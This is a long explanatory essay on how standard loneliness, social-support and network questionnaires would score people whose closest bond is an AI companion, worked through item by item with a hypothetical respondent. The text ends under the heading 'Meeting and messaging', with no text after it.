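# Would Loneliness and Social-Support Measures Count People Bonded Mainly to AI Companions as Socially Flourishing?

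## What social connection measures are for, and the population in question

Governments and researchers judge people's social lives largely by questionnaire. Respondents report how often they see friends and relatives, whether anyone would help them in trouble and how often they feel lonely, and statisticians turn the answers into national figures. Most of these questions were written when a friend or confidant was almost always human. Some people now confide in a conversational AI system every day, and some of them describe it as a friend or spouse. Suppose most people in a country had their closest bond with such a system and sincerely told survey interviewers that they were not lonely. The country's loneliness rate would be low. Would its other social statistics look equally good, and would the low rate mean that its people had good social lives?

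Governments need survey figures on social connection to find out which groups are worst off and whether their strategies have worked. The United Kingdom appointed a Minister for Loneliness in 2018, and Japan did the same in 2021. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, describes many newer strategies in *Social Connections and Loneliness in OECD Countries*. Almost all OECD countries collect data on social connection, though fewer than 40% of national surveys include loneliness. Much of the interest comes from health. *Social connection linked to improved health and reduced risk of early death* (2025), a World Health Organization news release, links loneliness to more than 871,000 deaths a year and mentions plans for a global Social Connection Index. If loneliness fell after a new programme of clubs and community cafés, officials would probably credit the programme, but the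 figure might fall just as far if nobody went to the clubs and people had started talking with AI systems at home.

### Loneliness, isolation and support

Loneliness is the unpleasant feeling that one's relationships fall short of what one wants. Social isolation means having few ties to other people, or little contact with them, regardless of how one feels about it. Perceived social support is the belief that someone would help, listen or care if one needed it.

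Social isolation, loneliness and a perceived lack of support don't always occur together. A hermit who lives in the hills by choice, sees the postman once a week and enjoys his own company is isolated but not lonely. A woman who eats with her husband and children every night can still be lonely if she feels that none of them knows her. Both may believe they have support. The hermit may be certain that the farmer down the valley would drive him to hospital, and the woman may be equally certain that her husband would drive her, even if he didn't ask how she felt.

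On this definition, loneliness is the gap between the relationships a person has and the relationships they want, so it can shrink either because they find better company or because they stop wanting it.

Survey data suggest that the hermit and the lonely wife are not rare exceptions. The OECD compared answers from 23 European countries in 2022 and found almost no relation between how often people had contact with others and how lonely they felt. On a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 or −1 a perfect one, feeling lonely most or all of the time had a correlation of −0.02 with meeting friends daily and −0.04 with daily remote contact with friends. Loneliness correlated more strongly with dissatisfaction with one's relationships, at 0.24. The correlations with contact may be weak partly because the analysts counted only extreme answers, "daily" and "most or all of the time". But *Examining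 social isolation and loneliness in combination in relation to social support*, a study of older Canadians, also cites several earlier studies in which isolation and loneliness correlated only weakly.

Researchers commonly divide social connection into structure, function and quality, as Holt-Lunstad (2024) does in *Social connection as a critical factor for mental and physical health*. Structure covers how many ties a person has, how varied they are and how much contact they involve. Function is what the ties provide, such as advice, money or comfort. Quality is how good or bad the relationships are, for instance how intimate or strained. WHO's *From loneliness to social connection* (2025) illustrates structure with the number of people one talks to, function with having someone to call when the car breaks down, and quality with warmth.

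Papers differ in how they categorize measures of social connection. In *Social connection and cognitive health*, DeAngelis, Burnside and colleagues (2026) compiled 77 such measures and classed loneliness under quality. *Social connections are differentially related to perceived and physiological age acceleration*, a study of older adults, puts loneliness under function, with perceived support. A reader who compares results for "function" across papers therefore has to check which measures each paper included.

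### AI companions and the people who bond with them

There is no agreed definition of an AI companion either. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) limits the term to synthetic partners that offer emotional support, such as the app Replika, and explicitly excludes assistants such as ChatGPT. A New York statute (published by the New York State Senate) covers systems that simulate a sustained human-like relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted questions about feelings and sustaining a dialogue about personal matters. The definition in the California Legislature's *CA SB243* depends on whether a system can meet a user's social needs. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* describes the Californian definition as slightly broader because it requires neither a memory of the user nor unprompted questions.

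These definitions all start from the product. Banks (2025), in *Measuring Machine Companionship*, starts from the relationship, because a designer's purpose does not determine how people will use a machine. She surveyed 467 people who used text-based AI for social purposes and asked each to name one companion. About three quarters of the companions ran on general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, and only a fifth on dedicated companion apps. These proportions can't be generalized to all users, because they partly reflect how she recruited. Her first and largest group came from a survey platform, and she then had to seek out app users. But they do show that a definition based on the product would miss many of the relevant relationships. An AI companion is therefore best understood as a conversational AI system that a person uses for an ongoing social or emotional relationship,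 whether or not a company sold it for that purpose.

The AI-bonded population is a hypothetical one in which most members' closest confidant is an AI companion. Its members still go to work, buy bread from people they recognise, and have parents and siblings. Most of them would not turn first to a human with a serious worry, and they do not experience this as a lack.

Colin can represent this population. He is 46, unmarried and childless, and works in a payroll office. He and his colleagues are civil and ask about each other's weekends. He phones his sister once a month, and they talk mostly about their mother's house. He belongs to no club. He types to a general-purpose chatbot for about an hour every evening, somewhat more than the average of 5.5 hours a week reported in Banks's survey. When a doctor sent him for a biopsy last year, he told the chatbot that night and never told anyone else.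 He calls the chatbot his closest friend and, when asked whether he is lonely, sincerely says no.

### Two readings of the same question

Colin has difficulty with questionnaire items that mention people, such as "There are people I feel close to" on the UCLA Loneliness Scale, a standard instrument. He can honestly answer it on either of two readings. On the strict reading, only human beings count as "people", "friends" or "someone", so he must answer with his sister and his colleagues in mind. On the inclusive reading, an AI companion counts too, and he can answer that he often feels this way. Other items on the scale leave more room for interpretation. For example, "I can find companionship when I want it" doesn't mention people.

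Definitions inside the questions do not always help. In one long-established network questionnaire, which DeAngelis and colleagues describe, respondents report how many close friends they have, defined as people they feel at ease with, can talk to about private matters or can call on for help. Colin is at ease with the chatbot and talks to it almost entirely about private matters. It fits the definition except that it is not a person, so he could answer either one or none.

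WHO's language has the same ambiguity. Its summary extends social connection to family, neighbours and "even people we chat with online", which sounds like the strict reading. But it also lists robot companions among the programmes that give people opportunities to connect, and chatbots among the technologies for delivering help. If a robot is a means of connection, and not just a comfort for people who lack it, the inclusive reading has some official support.

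The choice between the strict and inclusive readings matters more for some kinds of measure than for others. The isolation index in *Social Connection and Epigenetic Aging*, a study of biological ageing, runs from 0 to 5. A respondent gets one point for being unmarried, one each for less than monthly contact with children, with other family and with friends, and one for going to a club or group less than once a month. Written contact counts, and anyone who scores 3 or more is classed as isolated. Colin gets one point for being unmarried, one for not belonging to a club and, if having no children counts as having no contact with them, a third. He gets no point for other family because he calls his sister every month. The last point depends on whether the chatbot counts as a friend, so he scores 4 on the strict reading and 3 on the inclusive one, and is classed as isolated on both. A married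 man who otherwise lived like Colin would score 3 on the strict reading and 2 on the inclusive one, so he would be classed as isolated only on the strict reading.

The same study measures loneliness by asking how often respondents lack companionship, feel isolated from others and feel left out. Scores run from 3 to 9, and 6 or more counts as lonely. Colin might well answer "hardly ever" to all three questions and score 3, as expected on the inclusive reading. But he could give the same answers on the strict reading if he does not miss human company, because the questions are about feeling a lack. The statistics would then not distinguish him from the contented hermit, though Colin would say that he has a close friend and the hermit would not.

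A respondent may also switch between readings. Colin may think of the chatbot when a question is about having someone to open up to, but leave it out when he counts his friends. On Holt-Lunstad's scheme, he would then have weak structure but strong function and quality, a combination she assigns a low to moderate health risk. If he leaves the chatbot out of every answer, he has weak structure and weak function, which puts him in the moderate to severe range, or in the severe range if his dealings with his sister and colleagues count as poor. Her table is a conceptual sketch of likely risk, and she did not have AI companions in mind. For a person with few contacts but good support, she imagines help from "strangers or volunteers".

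Some evidence suggests that the mixed profile has been rare until now. *Patterns of Social Connection Among Older Adults in England* statistically sorted people with similar answers into five groups, none of which combined weak structure with strong function or quality. The study's explanation is that people without ties have little or no opportunity to receive support or intimacy, although a narrow set of ties can be enough. AI companions may break this dependence by offering people with limited human ties something that feels like support. The study covered only older adults, so the pattern may not have held for other people.

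Researchers already ask people like Colin such questions. Banks gave her participants an adapted version of the three-item loneliness scale, and *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) reports the same measure for AI companion users. In both cases, participants also chose the AI's role in their lives from a list that included friend, sibling and spouse, so a person could choose "spouse" and still count as unmarried on the isolation index.

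### Validity and flourishing

Construct validity is the degree to which a questionnaire measures what it is meant to measure. Predictive validity is the degree to which its scores forecast later outcomes, such as illness or death. A loneliness scale that mostly measured gloomy temperament would have low construct validity, but it might still have high predictive validity, since gloomy people may also fall ill more often.

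A loneliness score can also report feelings accurately but be a weaker guide to health, and this is the possibility that matters for the AI-bonded population. Colin's low score may accurately reflect how he feels, yet it may not predict his health as well as the same score would for a man with three close human friends. These predictions are based on past populations, in which people who did not feel lonely had rarely got their comfort from a machine. Holt-Lunstad notes that most measurement tools predate the widespread shift to digital socialising, and that few studies have distinguished non-human company.

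Even a score that was valid in both senses would leave open whether a person is socially flourishing, because having a good social life is different from scoring well on a measure of one. WHO has long defined health as complete physical, mental and social well-being, and more than the absence of disease. Holt-Lunstad infers from this that social health must be more than the absence of loneliness and isolation, although those two have received most of the recent attention. She also warns that a person with a low loneliness score may have little or no contact with anyone, so an assessor who looked only at that score would wrongly judge the person to be at low risk.

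The measures can also err in the opposite direction. If an AI companion can be a good friend, an index that leaves it out makes Colin's social life look poorer than it is. If it can't, his loneliness score makes his social life look better than it is. Which is true depends partly on evidence about what happens to people like him, and partly on whether a good social life is only a matter of how relationships feel or also of what they are. Theories of well-being disagree on that second question.

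## How loneliness scales are worded and scored, item by item

A loneliness score is a sum or average of answers to short statements, and an AI companion can affect some of those answers far more than others. Colin's chatbot may well change his answer about companionship, but it can hardly make him part of a group of friends. How much it lowers his score therefore depends on the mix of statements, which varies by scale.

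### The UCLA scale and its short forms

Psychologists at the University of California, Los Angeles, published the first UCLA Loneliness Scale in 1978. In *The Revised UCLA Loneliness Scale*, Russell, Peplau and Cutrona (1980) rebuilt it from ten statements expressing satisfaction with one's relationships and ten expressing dissatisfaction. They gave candidate statements to 162 students, who also answered six direct questions about how lonely they felt, and kept the statements that correlated best with those answers. The scale includes factual claims such as "There is no one I can turn to" alongside descriptions of feeling because students who agreed with those claims also tended to call themselves lonely. If many people like Colin agreed with such a claim but felt fine, the reason for including it would weaken.

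Version 3, the current 20-item form, dates from 1996. SPARQtools' *UCLA Loneliness Scale (Version 3)* lists 20 questions that all begin "How often do you feel", with answers from 1 (never) to 4 (always). Researchers reverse the scores on the positive items, so that a 1 becomes a 4 and a 2 becomes a 3, and then average all 20, so a higher score always means more loneliness.

In *UCLA Loneliness Scale (Version 3)* (1996), the psychologist Daniel Russell reported alphas of 0.89 to 0.94. Alpha measures how closely people's answers to the different items go together, and normally falls between 0 and 1. Scores a year apart correlated at 0.73. These figures show good consistency, but a scale that consistently mixed loneliness with something else could match them.

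The items fall into four kinds according to what an AI companion could do for them.

| Kind of item | Example | Version 3 (20 items) | 8-item form | 3-item form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names no partner | "lack companionship" | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Refers to "people", "others", "anyone" or "no one" | "no one you can turn to" | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| Concerns groups, the people nearby or exclusion | "part of a group of friends" | 7 | 3 | 2 |
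| Concerns temperament | "shy" | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Only the items that don't refer to other people apply to an AI companion without reinterpretation. In Version 3 of the UCLA Loneliness Scale, these items cover lacking companionship, feeling alone and being able to find companionship when one wants it. A chatbot that replies at any hour fits the last item very well.

The strict and inclusive readings differ on the eight items about "people" or "no one". Some of these items fit Colin's chatbot closely, except that it is not a person. For example, one is about how often he feels that "no one really knows you well", and he told only the chatbot about a biopsy.

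The items about groups and exclusion pose a different problem. Even a respondent who calls a chatbot a friend would struggle to call it a group of friends, or to count it among the people around him with whom he has a lot in common. It might make being left out hurt less, but it can't make other people include him. The temperament items have even less to do with what a companion provides. For example, a shy woman with a devoted husband and four good friends raises her loneliness score by reporting that she is shy.

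Sorting the items takes some judgement, since "isolated from others" could go in either of two rows. By this count, respondents using the inclusive reading could include an AI companion when answering 11 of the 20 items on version 3, three on the eight-item form and one on the three-item form. If their answers to all of those items moved from the loneliest to the least lonely, the score would fall by 55% of its range on version 3, 37.5% on the eight-item form and a third on the three-item form. Two surveys of the same people could therefore find effects of quite different sizes simply because one used a longer form.

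### Colin's score on the eight-item form

On the eight-item form provided by UCLA, respondents mark how often each statement describes them, from 1 (never) to 4 (often). Suppose Colin is slightly less contented than he first appeared. It sometimes bothers him that his colleagues go to lunch without him, and he sometimes feels cut off from others, but he still does not call himself lonely. On the strict reading, he takes "I lack companionship" to mean human company, of which he has little, and answers "often". He also answers "often" about having no one to turn to, which may understate his sister's support, though he didn't turn to her about the biopsy.

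The table gives his answers after reversal of the two positive items, 3 and 6.

| Item | Strict reading | Inclusive reading |
|---|---|---|
| 1. "lack companionship" | 4 | 1 |
| 2. "no one I can turn to" | 4 | 1 |
| 3. "outgoing" (reversed) | 3 | 3 |
| 4. "left out" | 3 | 3 |
| 5. "isolated from others" | 3 | 3 |
| 6. "can find companionship" (reversed) | 4 | 1 |
| 7. "unhappy being so withdrawn" | 2 | 2 |
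| 8. "around me but not with me" | 3 | 3 |
| Mean | 3.25 | 2.125 |
| Score from 0 to 100 | 75 | 37.5 |

To turn the mean into a score from 0 to 100, the scorer subtracts 1 and multiplies by 100/3, so a mean of 1 becomes 0 and a mean of 4 becomes 100. Colin's strict answers add up to 26, which gives a mean of 3.25 and a score of 2.25 × 100/3 = 75. His inclusive answers add up to 17, which gives a mean of 2.125 and a score of 37.5. Colin's life is the same in both columns. The whole difference in score comes from the three items he answers differently, each worth up to 12.5 points.

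Even on the strict reading, Colin could answer "never" to the first item if he took "lack" to mean feeling the absence of company, and his score would then be 62.5. Version 3 probably prompts this answer more often, because "How often do you feel that you lack companionship?" directs attention to the feeling. How respondents actually resolve such ambiguities would have to be tested.

The 37.5 points that remain on the inclusive reading come from Colin's reserve and how he gets on with the people around him. If a more generous reading also counted the chatbot among the "others" in item 5, and he answered "never", he would score about 29. To reach zero, he would have to become more outgoing and stop feeling left out at work. So on this form, the AI-bonded population would not appear free of loneliness just because everyone in it had a satisfying AI companion.

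### Three items and a disputed threshold

Large surveys seldom have room for even eight items. Hughes, Waite and colleagues (2004), in *A Short Scale for Measuring Loneliness in Large Surveys*, cut the revised UCLA scale to three questions that interviewers could read out over the telephone. The questions cover companionship, isolation and being left out, and the study of biological ageing used this scale. Each answer scores 1 for "hardly ever", 2 for "some of the time" or 3 for "often". Alpha was 0.72, lower than for the long scale, as expected with so few items, and the two scales correlated at 0.82.

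Colin scores 3 + 2 + 2 = 7 on the strict reading and 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 on the inclusive one. Only his answer to the companionship question changes. That question was a substitute. Hughes and colleagues had first selected the three statements most characteristic of the main cluster in their data, and the third was "I am unhappy being so withdrawn". They thought its wording was too complex to use over the telephone, so they replaced it with the next most characteristic statement, "I lack companionship". Colin is rarely unhappy about being withdrawn, so with the original statement he would have scored 5 on either reading.

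Whether a score counts as lonely depends on where the analyst sets the threshold. Gosling, Colle and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring loneliness*, gave the 3-item and 20-item scales to 1,742 French midwifery students. The short scale did about as well as the long one when the researchers treated loneliness as a matter of degree. When they divided the students into lonely and not lonely, the results varied widely with the threshold. On the short scale, 45% were lonely with a threshold of 6, but only 23% with a threshold of 7. A third common rule classes anyone who answers "often" to any item as lonely. Colin, who scores 7 on the strict reading, is lonely by all three rules on that reading and by none of them on the inclusive one. For other people, the result would depend on both the reading and the rule. Someone who scored 6 on the strict reading and 4 on the inclusive one, for example, would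 be lonely only on the strict reading under the first rule, and on neither reading under the second.

The Office for National Statistics notes in *Measuring loneliness* (2018), its guidance for the United Kingdom's official surveys, that there is no accepted threshold, and it suggests tracking the average score. Using the average removes one source of instability, but Colin's average still depends on what he takes companionship to mean. The guidance also rules out using the questions to diagnose individuals, so Colin's numbers are best read as the average for many people who would answer as he does.

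### The De Jong Gierveld scale

The main alternative to the UCLA scale is an 11-statement scale that Jenny de Jong Gierveld and her colleagues developed in the Netherlands, starting from 114 lonely people's written accounts of their experiences. Six statements are negative and mostly express a felt absence, such as "I miss having a really close friend". Researchers often treat these as a subscale for emotional loneliness, the lack of a close tie. The other five are positive and mostly describe available support, such as "There are many people I can trust completely". They form a subscale for social loneliness, the lack of a wider network. The manual from Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, by de Jong Gierveld and Theo van Tilburg, gives a typical reliability of 0.80 to 0.90 for the scale.

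Respondents answer "yes", "more or less" or "no". They get one point for each answer that indicates loneliness, and "more or less" always earns a point. On the full scale, a score of 0 to 2 means not lonely and 3 to 8 means moderately lonely.

Colin gets no points from the six negative statements, because he misses nobody and does not often feel rejected. He gets four points from the positive statements on the strict reading, because he has no one to talk to about daily problems, few people to lean on, few he trusts completely and no friends to call on. He gets no point for the fifth, about having "enough people" to feel close to, because he wants no more than he has. His total of 4 counts as moderately lonely. On the inclusive reading, the chatbot is someone to talk to and, if one friend counts as "friends", someone to call on. His total then falls to 2, which counts as not lonely.

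The manual reports average scores from five Dutch research projects. People without a partner averaged 3.2 to 4.1, while people whose main confidant was their partner, in a relationship they called very intimate, averaged 1.9 to 2.1. Counting the chatbot would therefore move Colin's score from the upper end of the range for single people to a level typical of people in close partnerships.

The last two points are harder for him to lose because the statements specify a quantity. Even if an AI companion counts as a person, one companion is not "plenty of people" to lean on or "many people" to trust. Few UCLA items require more than one person, so one excellent confidant can satisfy most of the UCLA items about people.

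Quantity matters even more on the six-item short form, which keeps the statements with "plenty", "many" and "enough" but drops those about having someone to talk to and friends to call on. Colin scores 2 whether or not he counts the chatbot. USC's *De Jong Gierveld Loneliness Scale* (2019), a University of Southern California scoring sheet, gives no threshold, only a range from least to most lonely, but the Dutch manual counts 2 as lonely. Under the bands in Statistics Netherlands' *Loneliness survey*, he would be "sometimes lonely". The short form therefore classes him as lonely either way, while the result on the long form depends on whether he counts the chatbot.

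Van Tilburg and de Jong Gierveld set the full scale's thresholds so that the proportion of people scored as lonely would match the proportion who said they were lonely when asked directly. They worked with adults aged 55 and over and call the thresholds tentative and tied to a culture and a time. This would be a weakness in an AI-bonded population, because the same method would produce a higher threshold if most people's closest confidant were an AI and few people called themselves lonely. Colin's strict score of 4 might then count as not lonely, though he would have no more people to trust than before.

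### Asking directly

A researcher can avoid much of this interpretation by asking people directly whether they are lonely. ONS recommends asking "How often do you feel lonely?", with five possible answers from "never" to "often/always", alongside the three-item scale, and using the direct question to report how many people are lonely. Colin would answer "hardly ever" or "never" whether or not he thinks of the chatbot as a friend. He would therefore not be counted as lonely in a British report that followed this advice, although he would be on the Dutch six-item form.

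Researchers long distrusted direct questions about loneliness because stigma may keep people from calling themselves lonely. In *One Lone Item*, Maher, Dragostinov and colleagues tested that suspicion with 352 people recruited in pairs, mostly couples and friends, who each rated both themselves and the other person. The researchers compared the two people's ratings to estimate how closely two measures agree after removing careless errors and each rater's own bias. After this adjustment, the statement "I often feel lonely" correlated at 0.97 with the three-item scale. Scores on the statement taken 10 to 14 days apart correlated at 0.74, slightly better than those of some longer scales. The researchers concluded that it produced no more bias than the indirect scales.

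This near-perfect agreement was found among people whose companions were presumably almost all human. The two measures could agree less among people bonded mainly to AI. On the strict reading, Colin often lacks companionship but never feels lonely, a combination that must have been rare among the 352 people. A survey that included both measures could detect this change as a lower correlation between them.

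In the British version for children aged 10 to 15, ONS replaced the question about "companionship", a hard word for children, with one about having "no one to talk to". A 13-year-old who talks with a chatbot every night could answer "hardly ever" without considering whether it is a companion. AI use may therefore lower loneliness scores more on the children's form than on the adults' form.

### Feelings and beliefs in one score

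Colin's mixed results fit a criticism psychologists were already making on other grounds. In *Reclassifying the UCLA ‘Loneliness’ Scales*, Maher, Dragostinov and colleagues argue that the revised UCLA scale combines an emotion with an assessment of one's social network. They found three clusters of items in answers from 21,589 people: lonely feelings, having support and having a community. Hughes and colleagues had taken all three questions for their short scale from the first cluster, so Maher and colleagues object to the common practice of treating it as a miniature of the long one. In August 2025, ONS added a notice to its guidance correcting the name "UCLA 3-item Loneliness Scale".

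The study of pairs strengthens the criticism. Maher and colleagues built a different three-item scale, taking one item from each cluster to mimic the full scale. Its adjusted correlation was 0.82 with the direct statement about loneliness and −0.84 with a measure of social support, so it tracked social support about as closely as loneliness. The items about having much in common with people nearby and having people to turn to were far more closely related to support than to feeling lonely.

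Not everyone accepts that the long scale measures several things. Russell found in 1996 that a single loneliness factor fitted the answers very well once he allowed for the positive or negative wording of the items. Gosling and colleagues also treated the scale as measuring one thing, partly because studies that found more than one factor found different ones. The De Jong Gierveld scale has the same problem, since its emotional items are all worded negatively and its social items all positively. But wording is a less convincing explanation of Maher's results, which come from comparing two different people's ratings. Whichever side is right about past respondents, answers that used to correlate can stop doing so when a new kind of companion satisfies some items and not others.

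A combined score could hide the difference between how lonely AI-bonded people feel and how much social connection they have. On the strict reading, people like Colin would report few lonely feelings and little connection. A researcher who saw only a middling total could not tell them from people with ordinary social lives who felt somewhat lonely. Changes over time would be equally hard to interpret. Maher and colleagues point to an earlier analysis in which young adults' scores rose over several decades. Most of the studies in it reported only totals from the UCLA scale, so nobody can tell whether feelings or networks had changed. If scores fell after AI companions became popular, the same uncertainty would remain. Maher and colleagues recommend reporting each component separately, which would help in both cases.

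Their other recommendation is to use a narrow scale when the interest is in loneliness itself. Maher and colleagues mention people who are disconnected but relatively content, which fits Colin well. Only the items about networks could identify him. Dropping them would make a survey a better measure of lonely feelings, but would remove its only evidence that he has nobody to turn to.

*How (Not) to Measure Loneliness* (Maes, Qualter and colleagues, 2022) reviews the eight most used scales and finds little evidence on measurement invariance, which means that items relate to loneliness in the same way in different groups. Without invariance, groups with equal scores may not be equally lonely. If AI users and non-users understand "no one I can turn to" differently, a gap between their average scores may reflect how they interpret the item as well as how lonely they are.

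### Questions tailored to the person

*The Measurement of Loneliness* (2025), a handbook chapter, argues that loneliness varies so much between people that asking everyone the same questions may miss what matters most in a given person's experience. A widow may miss talking with her husband, while a teenager may miss being in the group that makes weekend plans. The chapter proposes questions tailored to the individual and computerized tests that choose each new item based on earlier answers. It also criticizes the habit of comparing people with one another while neglecting how each person's loneliness changes.

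Tailoring the questions to Colin would help with the ambiguities in his case. An interviewer could find out that the chatbot is his confidant, ask about it by name and then ask separately about people. Asking him repeatedly could show whether he feels more cut off in the weeks when he talks to it most. But governments want to compare loneliness across regions and years, which requires a common scale. A computerized test can give different people different questions and still place them on one scale if researchers know how each item relates to loneliness in every group. Researchers would have to establish this anew for people bonded to an AI.

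Tailoring would also make the score depend even more on what each respondent thinks is missing. If Colin has stopped caring about human friendship, questions tailored to his concerns might not cover it.

### A deficit nobody feels

The definitions behind the scales also treat loneliness as a felt lack. ONS calls it a "subjective, unwelcome feeling", and the Dutch manual describes it as a lack that the person experiences as "unpleasant or inadmissible". On either definition, Colin's sincere denial nearly settles whether he is lonely. He may be mistaken about much of his social life, but he isn't lonely if he feels no lack.

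Even a perfectly valid loneliness scale would therefore give a score of zero to the contented hermit, a man with three close friends, and someone who wanted human company until an AI companion eased that desire. Better wording would not separate them, because none feels the lack the scale is meant to measure.

Gordy, Luo and colleagues (2021) argue in *The Missing Measure of Loneliness* that people need to be needed even if they don't feel that need, much as they need nourishing food even when they don't feel like eating. They observe that neither the UCLA scale nor the De Jong Gierveld scale has an item on this. Two other loneliness scales do, but only in their sections on romantic relationships. Gordy and colleagues propose adding two items throughout, one on whether the respondent feels important to someone else and one on whether they have good ways to contribute to other people's well-being.

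Such items would help if Colin noticed that nobody relied on him, but they would be less useful if he believed that the chatbot did. Gordy and colleagues accept that their items would record perceptions, and they warn that a mistaken belief in being needed can give a person false security. A survey needs questions about Colin's actual ties, and the help he gives and receives through them, to find out whether anyone depends on him or whom he could call on in an emergency.

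## How questions about support, friends and contact are worded and scored

Questions about support, friends and contact are more directly about Colin's relationships than a loneliness scale is, and a chatbot fits some of these questions much better than others. It can listen when he is worried about a biopsy, but it counts as a friend only if he uses the word loosely. It can't be a relative, meet him for lunch or sit beside him in a hospital waiting room.

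### A "special person"

Health researchers often measure perceived support with the Multidimensional Scale of Perceived Social Support (MSPSS). It has 12 statements, four each about family, friends and a "special person". The special person is someone who is around when the respondent is in need, shares their joys and sorrows, comforts them and cares about their feelings. *Work-Related Stressors among the Healthcare Professionals in the Fever Clinic Centers*, a study from the COVID-19 pandemic, lists all 12 statements.

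Respondents rate 12 statements from 1 (very strongly disagree) to 7 (very strongly agree), and researchers often average the answers. *A prospective study on the association between social support perceived by parents* treats an average of up to 2.9 as low support, 3 to 5 as moderate and 5.1 or more as high. Scores are fairly stable over time. In the original study, they correlated at 0.85 with scores two to three months later, according to *Anxiety, depression, stress, fear and social support during COVID-19 pandemic*.

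Only the word "person" in the four special-person statements rules out a chatbot. *Association between Stress and Social Support Perceived among Undergraduate Health Sciences Student* already interprets the role broadly, as "special person/counselor", so this person need not be a partner or close friend.

Suppose Colin answers 6 to items where he counts the chatbot and 2 to items where he has nobody to count. For the family items, he mildly agrees (5) that his sister tries to help him and would help him make decisions, mildly disagrees (3) that he gets the emotional support he needs from her, and strongly disagrees (2) that he can talk to her about his problems. The table shows his scores if he leaves the chatbot out, counts it only as a special person, or counts it as both a special person and a friend.

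| Statements about | Chatbot left out | Chatbot as special person | Chatbot as special person and friend |
|---|---|---|---|
| A special person | 8 | 24 | 24 |
| Family | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Friends | 8 | 8 | 24 |
| Total | 31 | 47 | 63 |
| Average | 2.58 | 3.92 | 5.25 |
| Level of support | Low | Moderate | High |

One chatbot can thus take him from low support to high. It can count as both his special person and a friend, as a devoted human friend can. This double counting makes the MSPSS very sensitive to how people read its questions. Eight of the 12 answers can change, which is two thirds of the scale's range, compared with 55% for the 20-item UCLA loneliness scale.

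A different answer to one statement could also lower Colin's score from high to moderate. He may be sure that the chatbot comforts him but doubt that it "cares about my feelings". If he answered 2 to that statement instead of 6, his average would fall to 4.92.

Only three of the parents (0.4%) in the study that gave the thresholds scored below 2.9, so the researchers merged low and moderate support into one category. Under that grouping, Colin's category would change only if the chatbot counted as both a special person and a friend.

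Researchers still use the MSPSS alongside loneliness scales. In *The Relationship Between Loneliness and Sleep Disturbances*, Choi, Brazeal and Lee (2026) analysed answers from 310 residents of the Mississippi coast and found that people with more support were less lonely. The answers were collected in 2018, before chatbots could hold the kind of conversation Colin has every evening. As with the loneliness items, the association could weaken among people bonded mainly to AI if they left their companions out when answering the support questions.

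### Counting relatives and friends

The six-item Lubben Social Network Scale is much harder for a chatbot to affect because respondents count people instead of rating how supported they feel. Three questions are about relatives and three are about friends: how many the respondent sees or hears from at least once a month, how many they can talk to about private matters, and how many they could call on for help. *Differences in Loneliness and Social Isolation among Community-Dwelling Older Adults*, a Japanese study, gives the points for each answer. An answer of none scores 0, one scores 1, two 2, three or four 3, five to eight 4, and nine or more 5. The total ranges from 0 to 30, and a higher score means a larger network.

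Colin hears from his sister every month and could call on her for help, but he doesn't talk to her about private matters, so he gets 2 points for her. On the strict reading, he gets no points for friends and his total is 2. On the inclusive reading, the chatbot adds one point on each of the three friendship questions and his total is 5. A score below 12 indicates isolation, so he counts as isolated either way. A single AI companion can add at most 3 points out of 30.

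The questions about relatives almost rule out counting an AI companion. One version, *Lubben Social Network Scale*, defines relatives as people related "by birth, marriage, adoption, etc…", while the *Lubben Social Network Scale* (2013) used in a health study mentions only birth and marriage. A woman who calls her AI companion her husband could count it as a relative only by ignoring what marriage normally means.

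A person with several AI companions could score higher. Some apps offer many characters, and a user who counted nine of them as friends on all three questions would earn 15 points, enough to clear the threshold without a single relative. *Social factors and the prevalence of social isolation* explains that Lubben and his colleagues chose the threshold to identify people whose ties lack redundancy, meaning that they have nobody to fall back on if one tie fails. Nine characters on one company's service could all disappear at once, so the threshold would miss someone it was meant to identify.

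*Trajectories of loneliness and objective social isolation*, a study of people using mental health services, used only the scale's two questions about monthly contact, on the grounds that the other four measure the perceived quality of support. Colin would score 1 or 2 out of 10 on the two contact questions. Boston College refers users to a 2006 study of older Europeans for the scale's thresholds, so they should be applied with some caution to Colin, who is 46.

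A simpler method is to ask how many close friends people have. The OECD reports that people in 22 European countries had four on average in the 2022 EU Loneliness Survey. Overall, 8% had none, with a range of 3% to 13% between countries. The Pew Research Center also found in 2023 that 8% had no close friends in the United States.

Colin has no close friends on the strict reading and one on the inclusive reading. Counting the chatbot would take him out of the 8% with no close friends but leave him three friends below the average. The share with no close friends is much more sensitive to AI companions than the average is, and it is the statistic governments are likely to watch. Respondents filled in the European survey online by themselves, so they had no interviewer to ask whether a chatbot counted.

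### Someone to count on

The Gallup World Poll, which covers every OECD country, asks people whether they have relatives or friends they can count on in times of need. In 2022 and 2023, an average of 10% said they had nobody, and the figure reached 20% in some countries.

Colin can answer yes on either reading because he has his sister. A yes-or-no answer can't show that she is the only person he could call, or that he told her nothing about the biopsy. The two readings can lead to different answers only for people with no reliable human tie. If Colin had no sister, he might say yes on the inclusive reading if he imagined lying awake with worry, but no if he imagined breaking a leg.

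The EU Loneliness Survey measures these needs separately. The figures below are the shares of people who said they "always" had someone for each need, averaged across 22 European countries.

| Someone to | Share who always have one | Could a chatbot fill the role? |
|---|---|---|
| Love them and make them feel wanted | 62% | If the respondent believes that it loves them |
| Help if they are sick in bed | 60% | Only with advice or by arranging help |
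| Do enjoyable things with | 58% | For talk and games, but not for a meal out |
| Confide in about private fears or worries | 57% | Yes, if it counts as "someone" |

A confidant was the least common of the four roles in most countries. It is also the role a chatbot fills best, so on the inclusive reading it could become the most common in an AI-bonded population. On that reading, Colin would count as always having someone to confide in, instead of having nobody.

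His answer about being sick in bed would hardly change. Software that can order a taxi or a prescription may do part of the work, but it can't help him to the bathroom. He would probably also still depend on people for loans. In a 2022 survey by Gallup and the technology company Meta, only 25% of respondents in France, 33% in Mexico and 39% in the United States always had someone who would lend them money.

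The same survey included questions about actual help given and received over the previous 30 days. In all three countries, more people said they had often given help than said they had often received it. The OECD suggests that some respondents may have overstated their generosity or failed to notice help they received. On the inclusive reading, Colin would report the opposite, because he gets advice and comfort every evening and rarely helps anyone. A survey with both questions could therefore reveal this imbalance, which he would not report as a problem.

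### Meeting and messaging

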